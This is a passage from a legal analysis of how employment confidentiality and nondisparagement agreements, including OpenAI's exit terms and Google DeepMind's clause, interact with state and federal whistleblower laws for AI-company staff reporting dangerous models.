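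Leaving out the prescribed statement makes the term unenforceable and is an unlawful employment practice under California's main discrimination law. The section sets no fixed fine, but business groups warned that workers could sue for punitive damages and attorney fees. The California Civil Rights Department's *Employment, Separation, and Settlement Agreements* (2022) gives an example of an unlawful clause, a promise to make no statement that would cause the company "harm or embarrassment." An employer offering severance must also tell the worker that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so.

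A coalition of 13 business and trade groups argued that SB 331 would "essentially eliminate" severance agreements, because employers pay for them partly to protect their reputations. The committee accepted that the agreements might lose some value to employers, but thought the loss was debatable. It reasoned that employers could still buy a release of legal claims and a promise to protect trade secrets. It also argued that they gain little from suing a former worker who has no money, and that a lawsuit draws attention to the accusation. The committee's reply leaves out that a nondisparagement clause deters workers from speaking, which is valuable even to an employer that never sues.

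The section has a gap because it exempts negotiated settlements of discrimination and harassment claims that the worker has already raised in court, before an agency, in arbitration or through the employer's internal complaint process. Section 1001 fills most of this gap, but only after a claim has reached a court or agency. A worker who complains to human resources and then negotiates a settlement may find that neither section protects her right to speak publicly.

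### Wording rules in Washington, Colorado and Illinois

Washington's Silenced No More Act, in force since June 2022, voids any agreement not to discuss conduct that the employee reasonably believed was illegal discrimination, harassment or retaliation, a wage violation, or sexual assault. It does not prescribe wording for agreements. An employer that asks a worker to agree to a void term, or tries to enforce one, owes the worker $10,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater, plus attorney fees. Because the worker can collect without showing any loss, the Act is a stronger deterrent than California's rule.

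The Washington act also covers conduct "recognized as against a clear mandate of public policy," a phrase that does not expressly require that a law be broken. The state's courts have sometimes found such a mandate in the value of human life. In *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996), the Washington Supreme Court held that a company could not fire an armored-truck driver for leaving his vehicle to save a woman from an attacker, although its rule against leaving the truck was otherwise reasonable. An employee at an AI company could argue that the same policy supports warning about a deadly product. But the driver acted in an emergency, while the employee would be predicting a harm that might never happen. The act also lets employers protect confidential information that does not involve illegal acts, and the results of a lawful safety test would probably qualify.

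Colorado regulates the wording in much more detail. Since August 2023, a term that limits discussion of alleged discrimination or unfair employment practices has been void unless it binds the employer equally and states that the worker may describe the underlying facts to family members, doctors, lawyers and certain others, and to any government agency without first notifying the employer. The contract must also state that these disclosures are not disparagement, and all parties must sign an addendum confirming that the agreement complies. An employer that presents an agreement that does not comply is liable for actual damages, legal costs and a $5,000 penalty for each violation. A court can reduce the penalty if the employer acted in good faith.

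Illinois's Workplace Transparency Act, in force since 2020, voids a term that an employer imposes as a condition of employment if it prevents truthful statements about unlawful employment practices. A term that the worker had a real chance to bargain over can survive if the contract affirms the worker's right to report such practices and crimes to the authorities, take part in agency proceedings, make disclosures the law requires, and get legal advice. If the contract omits these assurances, a court presumes that the employer imposed the term unless the employer proves otherwise.

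Amendments that took effect in January 2026 extended the Illinois act beyond discrimination and harassment to other violations of employment law, including wage and workplace safety rules. They also protect employees who act together over problems at work, and they let a worker who successfully challenges a contract recover consequential damages as well as attorney fees. Because the act covers only violations of employment law, it is still narrower than California's prescribed statement, which an employee can also rely on if she suspects that her company is cheating its customers.

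### A reasonable belief that conduct is unlawful

As introduced, SB 331 would have protected disclosures about "unlawful or potentially unlawful" acts. Opponents objected to "potentially unlawful", and the Senate committee agreed that the phrase could describe almost any conduct. The bill's author changed the wording to cover conduct that the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" is unlawful, the standard in section 1102.5. The aim was to protect a worker who describes harassment even if a court later decides it was not severe enough to break the law.

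The change narrowed the bill's protection for people who report new kinds of danger. Under the original wording, an AI employee could easily have called a release "potentially unlawful" when no court had yet applied the relevant laws to AI. Under the final wording, she needs facts that would lead a reasonable person to think the release breaks the law. She can be mistaken about the facts or the law, but the danger alone is weak support for her belief, because her employer will ask which law she had in mind.

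Company training can make the belief harder to prove. Google taught employees to avoid writing that the company had acted "illegally" or "negligently." In one exercise, a fictional employee feared that Google was rushing a product called the gStroller to market before it was safe. The training had him remove a passage about lawsuits and negligence before he emailed his manager. The San Francisco judge reasonably found that this did not prevent whistleblowing, since the employee still reported the safety problem. But an employee who follows such advice records only her worry about safety, and she would later have to show that she also suspected a violation.

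The standard does not help an employee who knows that the conduct is legal. If the tester in LawAI's biological-weapon example accepts her company's legal advice that no law prevents the release, neither the prescribed statement nor section 1102.5 covers her warning. If she has good reasons to find the advice unconvincing, both may still protect her.

Section 1107.1 removes this requirement for certain AI employees who report catastrophic risks. The legislature did not revise the prescribed statement to match, so an employer can copy it exactly into a contract without telling those employees that they may report dangerous but lawful conduct.

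## What AI companies' agreements have said since 2024

AI companies rarely publish the contracts their staff sign, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks, complaints and a few published policies. Much of this material concerns OpenAI. Vox published OpenAI's exit documents in 2024, and the company has released two versions of its policy on raising concerns.

### OpenAI's exit documents

OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had 60 days to sign an agreement or lose units they had already earned. Earlier paperwork had mentioned only a "general release," which usually means a waiver of legal claims, but the agreement also contained confidentiality and nondisparagement terms.

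The agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed was a breach, according to Piper's report as excerpted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes some of the wording, which required employees to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and not disclose them to "any other person directly or indirectly." Taken by itself, that last phrase includes a regulator and the employee's own lawyer.

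Departing employees were also asked to sign a clause that prohibited interference with OpenAI's business, but its scope was unclear. The LessWrong post originally said that it covered anything that might harm the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it was meant only to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships, and a note added to the post says he might be right.

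Most severance agreements offer new money in exchange for silence, but OpenAI threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called this "egregious and unusual," Business Insider reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, refused to sign OpenAI's agreement and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

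Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and wrote that he "did not know this was happening." Vox then published documents showing that he and other executives had signed papers that gave the company power over former employees' equity, as Gizmodo reported. One of the papers, dated April 10, 2023, set up the holding company that handles the equity. OpenAI soon withdrew the exit terms and released former employees from their nondisparagement promises, unless the promises were mutual.

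A carve-out for reports to government agencies would have solved only part of this problem, because someone who criticized OpenAI's safety work in a newspaper without revealing any secrets could still have lost her equity.

### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. On July 1 their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The lawyers alleged four faults in agreements that employees had signed to get jobs, severance or other payments, and cited earlier SEC orders for each.

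The lawyers objected to a nondisparagement clause that had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC, citing a 2022 order against the security company Brink's. They also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, a requirement the SEC had penalized at KBR and BlueLinx.

The lawyers compared OpenAI's secrecy about the agreements to J.P. Morgan's client releases, which clients had to keep confidential. Such a term is a particular problem under Rule 21F-17 because it keeps secret the main evidence of a violation, the agreement itself. The labor board made a similar point in *McLaren Macomb* about workers who cannot show a severance agreement to its investigators.

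Lastly, the lawyers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made employees waive whistleblower compensation, as agreements at BlueLinx and Health Net had. If the lawyers described the agreements accurately, this was probably their strongest point, because the SEC had repeatedly penalized companies for such waivers. The Monolith case shows that being a private company would not have been a defense for OpenAI.

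The published exit documents confirm the lifetime ban on criticism and the secrecy about the agreement. The evidence for the consent requirement and the award waiver is harder for outsiders to check, because the whistleblowers submitted their agreements to the SEC as exhibits to a confidential complaint.

The lawyers asked the SEC to investigate even if OpenAI was already changing its contracts. They pointed out that KBR had paid a penalty even though it agreed to fix its form. They also wanted a public case so that employees at other AI companies would know they could report to the government. They based this argument partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

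Stephen Kohn, one of the lawyers, said the SEC had responded to the complaint. The Washington Post, which broke the story in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. As of December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. Its investigations are normally confidential, so it may have looked into the complaint and dropped it.

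Five senators asked Altman for information about employee agreements that might keep staff from reporting risks to regulators, Whistleblower Network News reported. In a separate letter on August 1, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new versions. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. A low number would have been ambiguous because employees who ask permission identify themselves as possible whistleblowers, so those with the most serious information may be the least likely to ask.

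Grassley's letter also shows the limits of a complaint based on securities law. He cited a news report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet its own May launch date. Employees said the company had "squeezed" the tests. Hurrying a safety test was not in itself illegal in the United States in 2024, so unless OpenAI had misled investors about the testing, employees had nothing to report about the rushed schedule under Rule 21F-17.

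### The demand for a right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

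The signatories asked companies to promise not to make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding equity that people had already earned. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and that employees should use the anonymous process first once it existed. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to warn the public.

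One of them, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, told a Senate committee in September 2024 that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own. He supported independent oversight and argued that companies must share safety test results (Saunders, 2024).

Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* discusses the open letter and distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. He defines trade secrets as information about how a system works that would help another organization copy it. His definition of confidential information also includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. A contract that protected only trade secrets would let an employee reveal that a model had failed a test, but not how to build the model.

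The two categories can overlap, because a report of a failed test may include the prompts that got past the model's safeguards. That is a reason to limit who sees the prompts, but a much weaker reason to forbid an employee from telling a government office that the model failed.

### OpenAI's policy in 2024 and 2026

The October 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy treated safety concerns mainly as rule violations. Its examples included violations of laws, regulations or company policies on "the safe development, testing, or use of AI." OpenAI (2024) classed objections to a product launch that did not involve misconduct as concerns about business decisions and referred them to the teams responsible for the subject. An employee who thought a lawful launch was dangerous could therefore have her concern sent back to the people who had planned it.

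The 2024 policy's terms on reporting outside the company closely resembled a standard carve-out. OpenAI stated that it did not prohibit anyone from reporting concerns or providing documents to the discrimination agency, the labor board, the SEC, or any other agency "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations." Unlike J.P. Morgan's agreements, the policy covered voluntary reports. It did not mention Congress or specify whether an employee had to notify the company first.

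OpenAI replaced this text on January 12, 2026, less than two weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. The new policy has a separate category, "AI Safety Concerns," for any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society (OpenAI, 2026). The examples include insufficient protection against known misuse and "emerging risk from new model capabilities," neither of which requires a violation of law. An employee acts in good faith if she reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, which is much easier to show than a reasonable belief that someone broke the law.

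The new version also says staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not tell OpenAI beforehand. The listed authorities now include Congress and any government body legally authorized to receive reports, even if it has no enforcement role. That addition matters for practices that are dangerous but lawful, because no agency may have a rule to enforce against them.

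The policy gives California's attorney general as an example of an outside authority and says staff can use the attorney general's hotline to report possible violations of law, "including" failures to comply with SB 53 or "potentially catastrophic safety issues." A company lawyer could argue from the word "including" that a catastrophic safety issue counts only if it is also a possible violation. The broader reading, that staff can report such issues even when they are lawful, is more convincing because the policy allows staff to take "concerns" to outside authorities and defines safety concerns without mentioning illegality. Listing catastrophic issues separately would also make little sense if they counted only when they broke the law.

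On this reading, OpenAI's policy goes further than the older laws on carve-outs require. It also applies to more people than SB 53's protection for covered employees, because it includes interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company.

The old wording was more favorable to employees in two respects, though. The 2024 version expressly allowed people to provide "documents or other information" to agencies. The 2026 version mentions reporting concerns and providing information, but not documents, and its examples of misconduct include taking documents outside OpenAI's computer systems "unless protected by law." An employee with evidence of a lawful danger would have to work out whether any law protects her copying it. She could still describe the tests without documents, but an official would find it harder to assess her account.

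The old version also applied its assurance to "anyone," while the 2026 version applies it to "you," which the policy defines as OpenAI's current personnel and others providing services to it. The main text does not mention former employees, though an appendix extends the protections to them where European Union law requires it. The policy may therefore not protect a researcher who resigns in San Francisco because of a dangerous release.

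OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then escalate the issue to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the appropriate people have been involved. OpenAI does not treat this as a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. The process may correct a decision made without enough information, but it is less useful to an employee who thinks the right people knew the risk and chose badly.

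### What remains secret, and who may hear it

The 2026 policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. In a public statement about the revision, OpenAI (2026) similarly said that employees may raise concerns but that it still prohibits current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures." It explained that its technology affects US national security.

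The exception in that statement does not specify which disclosures the law protects. Valley Radiology's agreement had a similar exception for whatever "applicable law" allows, and it did not save the clause. OpenAI's exception comes from a summary that may not match its contracts, and the policy itself is much clearer. But someone who reads only the summary could easily conclude that disclosures about lawful but dangerous practices are not protected.

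European staff have somewhat more freedom to speak publicly. According to the policy's appendix, EU whistleblower laws may protect disclosures to the media in limited circumstances, for example when an employee reasonably believes there is an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest." But the EU section mainly covers possible breaches of EU law. The Irish section is broader because its list of relevant wrongdoing includes actions that endanger "health, safety, or the environment." The policy's main text gives American employees no comparable option to go to the press.

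### Whether a policy can amend a signed contract

The 2026 policy helps an employee most if it limits what OpenAI can do under the confidentiality agreement she signed, but it is uncertain whether it does. Many employment contracts provide that only a signed document can amend them, and employers usually write policies so that they can change them without employees' consent. OpenAI replaced its earlier policy after 15 months, and a later version could drop the reference to catastrophic safety issues.

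However, an employee may not need to prove an amendment. Confidentiality agreements typically prohibit disclosures that the company has not authorized, as Mary Cafasso's did. If the company then publishes a policy telling staff they are free to report safety concerns to Congress, it has arguably authorized those reports. Courts also sometimes hold a company to a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even if the promise was not part of a contract. Because OpenAI used the word "always", it would have difficulty arguing that an employee's reliance was unreasonable.

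The company could best argue that it authorized her to report a concern, but not to hand over every confidential detail behind it. A judge could accept that argument for model weights or unrelated research and still protect her for sharing a summary of the test results. The policy would help her less against a trade secret claim. In it, the company promises not to retaliate against her, but the policy doesn't mention trade secret lawsuits, and the federal immunity applies only if she suspects a violation of law.

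An employer also cannot rely on a policy to satisfy the SEC if the contract itself is defective. Health Net's forms show that one good paragraph does not fix an agreement if another paragraph contradicts it, and an employee who rereads her contract before calling a regulator may never look for the policy. Employers would be safer putting the exception in the contract and telling people who signed older versions that it applies to them.

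OpenAI's policies are public, but the agreements its staff sign today are not, so outsiders cannot check whether the two match. The company said it treats trade secrets similarly to "other companies in our industry," but it quoted none of their terms. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from its models, that nondisparagement clauses would not stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that such a clause exists. This promise covers a wider audience than OpenAI's policy does, but it concerns criticism and does not clearly permit anyone to reveal confidential test results.

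### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

The old OpenAI clause had a close counterpart in Britain. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London who resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts, told the BBC that "in principle" she could not criticize Google for the rest of her life. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she had stopped working in April, the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, using sick leave and holiday time.

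On October 21, the day her interview appeared, her former colleague Andreas Kirsch posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had also quit over military work. He wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. He had raised the problem in a formal protected disclosure in September, but nothing changed. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) also quotes him as writing that staff were "scared to speak out about AI safety" because of their contracts.

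Current employees then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees. The public knows these agreements mainly through such reports and the clause that Kirsch posted, so the documents may contain an exception elsewhere.

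The missing exemption is surprising because Google's American employment agreement, which workers challenged in *Doe v. Google*, protected disclosures to agencies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded in the United States, so a researcher in London who suspected that it had misled investors could report to the SEC. The agency could argue that a ban on all criticism impeded her in violation of Rule 21F-17, but it is less certain whether the rule applies to an employment contract made in Britain.

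On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce its nondisparagement clause against people who had left. Four days later, a spokesperson said Google had "updated our terms for new hires" by removing the part of the clause that applies after employment ends. New hires therefore still promise not to criticize Google while they work there, and existing contracts did not change. NDTV reported that employees asked the company to remove the clause from those contracts too.

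The employees had good reason to want more than a promise. The executive's statement was an internal message, so someone who left years ago may never see it, and it does not tell current staff what the company might do while they still work there. A former employee whom Google sued could still cite the statement, and a court might well hold the company to it. Google would give up little by rewriting the contracts if it does not intend to use the clause.

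In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids any part of a worker's agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure. A disclosure can qualify if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several listed problems. These include crimes and breaches of legal duties, but also dangers to health and safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law. A DeepMind researcher with test results showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore have a much stronger initial case for protection than a colleague in California who had to identify a legal violation.

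The British protection still depends on what Liguori discloses and to whom. The law sets stricter conditions for telling a newspaper than for telling the employer or a designated regulator. It also protects disclosures of information, so a statement that a company's strategy is immoral may not qualify. In her resignation letter, she called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea," which is a judgment about where the technology is heading. A nondisparagement clause could cover that judgment even if section 43J protected every report of a specific danger.

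A void clause can still deter people. IBTimes UK reported that one DeepMind employee doubted a court would enforce the ban but thought it would silence colleagues anyway. The employee concluded that an unenforceable clause could only be there "to basically intimidate people." Google responded that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels and that its policies prohibit retaliation. Those channels may help an employee whose managers have overlooked a danger, but they do not let her warn anyone outside the company if its leaders understand the danger and decide to proceed.

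## Laws that protect reports of danger without a violation, from federal contracts to SB 53

Some American laws protect a worker who reports a serious danger even if nobody has broken the law, as Britain's Employment Rights Act does. Most of them cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Congress first applied this standard to federal employees and later to the staff of government contractors, and New York and Illinois now apply it to private employers. These laws mainly forbid retaliation and do little to restrict confidentiality agreements. California's SB 53 also restricts the agreements, but only for some staff at companies that train the largest AI models.

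### A test written for federal employees

The test dates from the *Civil Service Reform Act of 1978*, which protected federal employees who disclosed violations of law or such dangers. According to a study in the files of the Alaska Legislature, Congress meant to protect only reports of specific and significant harm to public safety. A Senate committee wrote in its report on the bill that an employee who complained that the Environmental Protection Agency was doing too little for the environment would not be protected, but a nuclear engineer who warned that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would be. By that standard, a claim that AI companies are moving too fast is too general, while a report that a particular model gave testers a working recipe for a toxin is probably specific enough.

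The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, whom the Interior Department removed as chief of the US Park Police after she spoke to The Washington Post about security in the areas her officers patrolled. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the board reviewing her removal had assessed her disclosures incorrectly. It set out three factors for assessing such disclosures, which Gilbert Employment Law's *MSPB Upholds Former Park Police Chief’s Removal* lists as the likelihood of the harm, when it may occur, and its potential consequences. The court heard the case again in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) and ruled partly in her favor. According to Gilbert Employment Law's *Court Backs Prominent Whistleblower*, the judges rejected the charge over her public remarks about a rise in traffic accidents on a parkway, but upheld a charge that she had revealed budget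 deliberations to the same reporter.

Accidents on the parkway had already increased, so the judges did not have to speculate much. A warning about an AI model is harder to assess under the three factors because the possible harm may be enormous while its likelihood and timing are unknown. Test results would help an employee because they show what the model can already do, even if nobody can predict who will misuse it.

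Federal employees can generally make a protected disclosure to anyone, including people outside the government, according to guidance from the ATF, the federal firearms agency. The *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* also bars agencies from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement unless it states that it does not alter employees' existing rights. This required carve-out expressly mentions reports to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety."

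The federal statement is a better starting point for a carve-out that covers lawful but dangerous practices, because neither the SEC's model wording nor California's prescribed statement mentions danger. But the federal statement is hard to read. For most rights it only refers employees to "controlling Executive orders and statutory provisions," so an employee without legal training would not learn from it that she may talk to a newspaper.

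Under the 2012 act, criticism of a lawful policy decision does not normally count as a disclosure, but it does if the employee reasonably believes that the decision creates a substantial and specific danger. The belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reach the same conclusion. Another provision protects employees who reveal that research or technical information is being suppressed, if they reasonably believe the suppression will cause such a danger. A government scientist who tests AI models therefore has clearer protection than a tester at the company that built them, as long as the information is not classified and no law specifically prohibits its disclosure.

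Some advocates fear the government is weakening these rights. In June 2026 the National Whistleblower Center (2026) objected to a nondisclosure agreement the Office of Personnel Management proposed for federal employees. It argued that the office lacked authority to create a catch-all category of confidential information and penalize employees who disclosed it without written clearance.

### Employees of government contractors

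Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code applies the test to federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. It forbids reprisals against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is evidence of a substantial and specific danger. Congress enacted it in 2013 as a four-year trial and made it permanent in 2016. Section 4701 of Title 10 contains nearly the same rule for contractors of the Defense Department and NASA.

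Read literally, both sections protect an employee who reports a danger, even if her work has nothing to do with the government. Section 4712 covers mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law only if they relate to a federal contract or grant, but it does not set that condition for danger. Section 4701 lists danger in a separate paragraph that does not mention contracts. Google has a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, so a Google engineer could argue that section 4701 protects her report about a dangerous consumer product.

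The engineer's reading fits the text better, though Google could reply that Congress wrote these sections to protect public money and is unlikely to have meant to regulate a company's whole business because it had sold the government one license. The engineer would also first have to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, who may be reluctant to investigate a product the government did not buy.

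Both sections also protect an employee only if she reports to certain recipients. These are members of Congress, representatives of its committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement agencies, courts, grand juries, and people inside the company who are responsible for investigating misconduct. Neither section protects her if she tells a newspaper, an outside researcher, or a government office that specializes in AI safety, unless that office oversees the contract or enforces the law.

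Neither section protects a contractor's employee who learned of the danger while providing services to an intelligence agency, or whose report relates to such an agency's activities. Neither gives anyone a new right to disclose classified information. These limits could exclude some of the most serious reports about military and intelligence uses of AI.

Both sections limit the effect of a confidentiality agreement, although neither forbids an employer to write one that prohibits these reports. The employee's rights "may not be waived by any agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment." A contractor therefore cannot justify dismissing her by citing the secrecy clause she broke. It is less clear whether the company could sue her for breach while she still worked there or after she resigned. She could argue that the lawsuit was a reprisal. But the remedies are mostly those of an employment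 dispute, such as reinstatement and back pay, and the text does not mention former employees.

An employee has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to report. The agency head then has 30 days to order or deny a remedy. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Agencies must also ensure that contractors inform their employees of these rights in writing, so employees should receive a notice that mentions danger even if their contracts do not.

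### The contracting rule on secrecy agreements

A separate rule does restrict what contractors write in their agreements. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017) is a clause, 52.203-19, that agencies insert in their contracts. It bars a contractor from requiring employees or subcontractors to sign or obey a confidentiality agreement that restricts them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse related to a government contract. It covers only reports to a federal investigator or law enforcement official authorized to receive them.

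The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the clause in all contracts except those for an individual's personal services. Its *Prohibition on Contracting with Entities that Require Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements* (2017) also requires bidders to make a formal statement about their confidentiality agreements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Solicitation provision and contract clause* applies both requirements to Defense Department purchases.

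The contractor must tell current employees that conflicting terms in their old agreements are no longer in effect, and it must pass the same duties on to its subcontractors. If the government finds that the contractor has not complied, it cannot spend appropriated money on the contract. For an AI company with a $100 million contract, losing that funding would cost far more than the SEC's largest penalty for restrictive wording. But the threat is credible only if the agency is willing to give up a supplier it may depend on.

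The clause has two gaps that matter to a departing employee. It does not apply to confidentiality agreements that arise out of civil litigation, so it would not cover the settlement of a lawsuit over her dismissal. It also requires the contractor to send the notice about old agreements only to current employees.

The clause's more important limitation is that it covers reports of waste, fraud and abuse, but not of danger. A contractor can therefore comply by writing a carve-out that never mentions safety, even though section 4712 forbids it to punish an employee who reports a danger. If an AI company falsely tells the Pentagon that its model passed a safety test, the employee who ran the test can report possible fraud, and the clause forbids the company to use a confidentiality agreement to stop her. If the company honestly reports that the model failed and the Pentagon buys it anyway, section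 4712 may still protect her job if she reports the danger, but the clause does not limit her confidentiality agreement.

### New York and Illinois

Under the version of Labor Law section 740 in McKinney's Consolidated Laws of New York's *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021), New York used to protect private employees who reported a substantial and specific danger only if a violation of law created it. The law did not protect an employee who reported a lawful danger or who was mistaken about the law. In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), the New York Appellate Division upheld the dismissal of a worker's suit and explained that such a claim required "proof of an actual violation."

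Under the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022), an employee may report a practice that she reasonably believes either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger. Since amendments took effect in January 2022, a dangerous practice no longer has to be illegal for the report to be protected. The section now also covers former employees and individual contractors, which matters for people AI companies hire temporarily to test models. Covered workers may report to a supervisor or to almost any public body, including Congress, a state legislature, a regulator or the police.

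An employee who wants to tell a public body must normally make a good-faith effort to notify her employer first and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows about the practice and will not correct it. The second exception fits a tester whose managers have read her results and decided to release the model anyway.

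Section 740 does not mention confidentiality agreements, but it forbids an employer to "threaten" or "penalize" a current or former employee for a protected report, and a lawyer's letter demanding damages arguably does both. The section also gives the employee a stronger public-policy defense if the company sues for breach, because New York's legislature has decided that people should be able to report dangers even when no law is broken. The employer could answer that the legislature chose to regulate retaliation and not contracts. A judge might accept either argument, so an employee can't be sure of the outcome when deciding whether to speak.

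Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Whistleblower Act* prohibits any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting a violation of law to the government, but it does not cover reports of lawful dangers. Section 15, which forbids retaliation, also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger. *Public Act 103-0867*, which took effect in January 2025, added that protection to section 15 but left section 10 unchanged. An Illinois employer can therefore keep a policy against reporting lawful dangers to the government, even though it cannot lawfully punish an employee who ignores the policy. An employee who reads only the policy would reasonably conclude that she had to stay silent.

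The Illinois act is otherwise generous. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists and may report it to a government agency, a supervisor, a company officer or a board member. Retaliation includes "any non-employment action that would dissuade a reasonable worker" from making a report, which could well include a threat to sue under a confidentiality agreement. An employee who wins is entitled to a $10,000 civil penalty, plus back pay and other relief.

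### How SB 53 restricts contracts

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code, effective January 1, 2026. According to FindLaw, a legal information site that publishes the section's text, a frontier developer may not adopt, sign or enforce any rule, policy or contract that stops a covered employee from making certain disclosures. It also may not retaliate against the employee for making them. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

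An earlier draft of the bill did not mention contracts, but the final text does. The act's findings do not explain the change, but it avoids the gap that LawAI found in laws against a restrictive "rule, regulation, or policy." Employees do not have to argue that a standard form is a policy, and the ban also applies to a severance agreement that the company negotiates with one person.

Subdivision (b) separately forbids a frontier developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. It is weaker than subdivision (a) because it prohibits entering into such a contract but not enforcing one, so a developer might argue that it does not affect agreements signed before 2026. Subdivision (a) does prohibit enforcement, so an old agreement cannot stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic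 danger or a violation of SB 53 itself.

A harder question is when a contract "prevents" a disclosure. The better reading, and the one closer to the SEC's approach, is that a contract does so if its terms forbid the disclosure. Suppose an AI company's agreement bans all disclosure of confidential information, with a standard carve-out for reporting violations of law to agencies. The company could argue that the agreement prevents nothing, because section 1107.1 would stop it from enforcing the ban against a covered employee who reported a lawful danger. But by that argument almost no contract could break the rule, since the law would always make the offending term unenforceable. "Prevent" is stronger than "impede," the word used in Rule 21F-17, so a court may not go as far as the SEC does with clauses that merely discourage a report.

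The act does not prescribe wording for a carve-out. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advised developers to consider updating employee contracts to support protected reporting, and to check that their contractors' agreements are consistent with the law. A cautious developer would add a sentence stating that employees may report catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law.

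### Who may receive the report

Under section 1107.1, a covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She may also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers, and LawAI pointed out that the law makes no exception even for imminent danger.

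Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, complained that the act leaves unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This probably makes little difference, because the US attorney general is a federal authority in any case. The act also requires the attorney general to send annual reports to California's legislature and governor, which makes sense only for the state official.

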